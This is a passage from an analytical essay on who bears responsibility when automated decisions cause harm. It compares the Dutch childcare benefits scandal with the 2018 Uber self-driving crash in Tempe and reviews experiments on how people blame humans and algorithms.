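According to the same decision, the director-general of the tax administration told the authority in July 2017 that the benefits department held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The department's director corrected these statements in April 2019. The authority treated them as the minister's failure to cooperate and took them into account when it set the fine. Responsibility here moved up from an official to his minister, the opposite of what the crumple zone predicts.

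The second fine, in April 2022, concerned a separate blacklist of people whom the tax administration suspected of fraud. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens counted at least 244,273 people and 30,000 entrepreneurs on it. The trade publication Nextens puts the fine at €3.7 million, which is less than €14 per person listed, and notes that the government was in effect fining itself.

The government promised at least €30,000 in compensation to each wrongly accused parent. By June 2021 it had paid 19,000 parents, which comes to at least €570 million, more than 200 times the first fine. Amnesty objected that many parents would wait years and that the scheme did not compensate them for discrimination. The money came from public funds, so taxpayers, including the victims, helped pay for it.

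Individual officials seem to have faced few public consequences. According to a January 2021 newspaper headline cited by Amnesty, prosecutors would not criminally investigate the tax administration. Dutch case law has long treated the central state as immune from prosecution, so the absence of a trial is weak evidence that nobody was at fault. Any disciplining of staff may also have been kept private.

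No outside software maker was blamed either. Amnesty refers to the model's programmers as the tax administration's own, so the same organisation built and used the model. The case therefore does not show whether a commercial supplier would have escaped blame.

### A test car in Tempe

In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who was there to take over if necessary, was looking at her phone.

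The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, and some months earlier it had cut the crew from two people to one. The board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

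In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

The table sorts the consequences of both cases by the four senses of responsibility.

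| Sense | Dutch childcare benefits | Tempe crash |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the harm | Harsh repayment rules, strict officials, courts that upheld the rules, and the model for some families | An inattentive driver, software that failed to recognise a pedestrian, and Uber's decisions about brakes and crew |
| Blame | The inquiry blamed the tax administration, the legislature and the courts | A court convicted the driver, and investigators also criticised Uber |
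| Having to explain | Ministers and senior officials, under oath | Uber and the driver, to investigators |
| Paying | The state | Uber, in a private settlement |

Tempe looks like a textbook crumple zone if one considers only the criminal case, but the last row shows that the company answered for the crash before anyone had charged the driver. Vasquez also did something clearly wrong, unlike many of the people in Elish's argument. It seems fair to blame her, but it is hard to see why the people who removed the second crew member and switched off the emergency brakes were not prosecuted.

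The case is weak evidence about Europe. An American prosecutor has wide discretion over whom to charge, and because Vasquez pleaded guilty, no jury weighed her conduct against Uber's. Criminal law also varies within Europe. Dutch and French prosecutors can charge companies with crimes, while Germany punishes companies through administrative fines. Several countries have since rewritten the rules for drivers of automated cars. Above all, the Tempe case became famous partly because the driver was the one convicted, so it cannot show how often that happens. Similarly, the fine that the Dutch data protection authority announced against Uber in August 2026, for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically, does not show that companies are always penalised.

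### Experiments on blame

Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers choose the cases and change one detail at a time. Edmond Awad and colleagues did this in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). Their participants read about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. A main driver controlled the car and a second driver could step in, and each could be a person or a machine.

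When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether person or machine, but when both did, they blamed the machine less. The second case resembles Tempe, where the software failed to recognise Herzberg and the driver failed to watch the road. Awad and colleagues worry that juries who think this way will put too little pressure on manufacturers to fix their software, and suggest that legislators set safety standards instead.

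The result supports a limited version of the crumple zone idea. People blamed a faulty machine more than a driver who did nothing wrong, so they do not automatically blame the nearest human. But when the human also makes a mistake, people seem to pay less attention to the machine's. Anyone who must supervise software for hours will eventually make a mistake.

*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), by Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha, reports two experiments on bail decisions, each with 200 participants, who were asked about several kinds of responsibility separately. Participants blamed an AI system and a human about equally for the same task, and considered them similarly responsible for causing the outcome. They expected both to justify their decisions, but gave the human more of the duty to make sure that things go well in future. Asking only who was "responsible"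 would have hidden these differences.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer examined whether people are more inclined to hold a doctor liable for accepting an AI system's advice or for rejecting it. They gave a representative sample of 2,000 American adults one of four stories about a doctor whose treatment harmed a patient. When the system had recommended standard care, participants were less inclined to hold the doctor liable if she had accepted the advice than if she had rejected it. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly protect her.

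This would give a cautious doctor a reason to accept the machine's advice, much as Polish counsellors avoided trouble by leaving profiles unchanged. But a doctor who rejected standard advice also departed from standard care, and participants may have been reacting partly to that.

The evidence is different for public officials. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-Makers* (2024), by Adam Ozer, Philip Waggoner and Ryan Kennedy, reports two experiments on three representative American samples. Participants were asked how much they blamed a judge who had agreed or disagreed with an algorithm. Overall, neither choice changed the blame in the way critics of algorithms had predicted, and advice from an algorithm did not affect blame significantly differently from advice from other sources. However, some participants blamed the judge more for agreeing if they thought she was abdicating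 her responsibility.

The studies of doctors and judges seem to conflict, but one measured legal liability and the other measured blame. Medicine also has an accepted standard of care, which makes it easy to see when a doctor departs from it. It is unknown whether Europeans would treat a benefits caseworker like the doctor or like the judge. If they would treat her like the judge, she has less to fear from public opinion when she overrules a score than she may think. Her manager's opinion probably matters more to her, but none of these experiments measured it.

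The experiments also help explain why the Dutch scandal ended so differently from Tempe. Each experimental story describes one harmful event and one identifiable person, which is also what a prosecutor sees after a crash. The Dutch inquiry looked at thousands of similar decisions over several years, and it would have been absurd to blame them all on one official's carelessness. One wrongly refused parent in 2014, with no journalist or MP interested in her, might well have blamed the official whose name was on the letter.

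### Records that would settle the question

Researchers would need records of ordinary failures, not just famous cases, to learn who usually takes the blame. They would start with all the automated or partly automated decisions that courts, ombudsmen and agencies have reversed. For each decision, they should record who was disciplined, dismissed or fined, who paid compensation and how long the claimant waited. They should also include cases in which no one faced consequences, because newspapers rarely report those and they may be the majority.

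If an agency compensates a claimant and then recovers the money from its software supplier under their contract, the supplier has paid, but the public record names only the agency. Insurance payments can hide the final payer in the same way.

The most revealing comparison would be between the discipline rates for employees who followed a wrong recommendation and for those who overruled a right one. If agencies disciplined 2% of the first group and 10% of the second, caseworkers would have a strong reason to agree with the software, even if no scandal had ever ended with a caseworker's dismissal. Agencies could publish these figures without naming anyone, and national audit offices could check them against personnel files.
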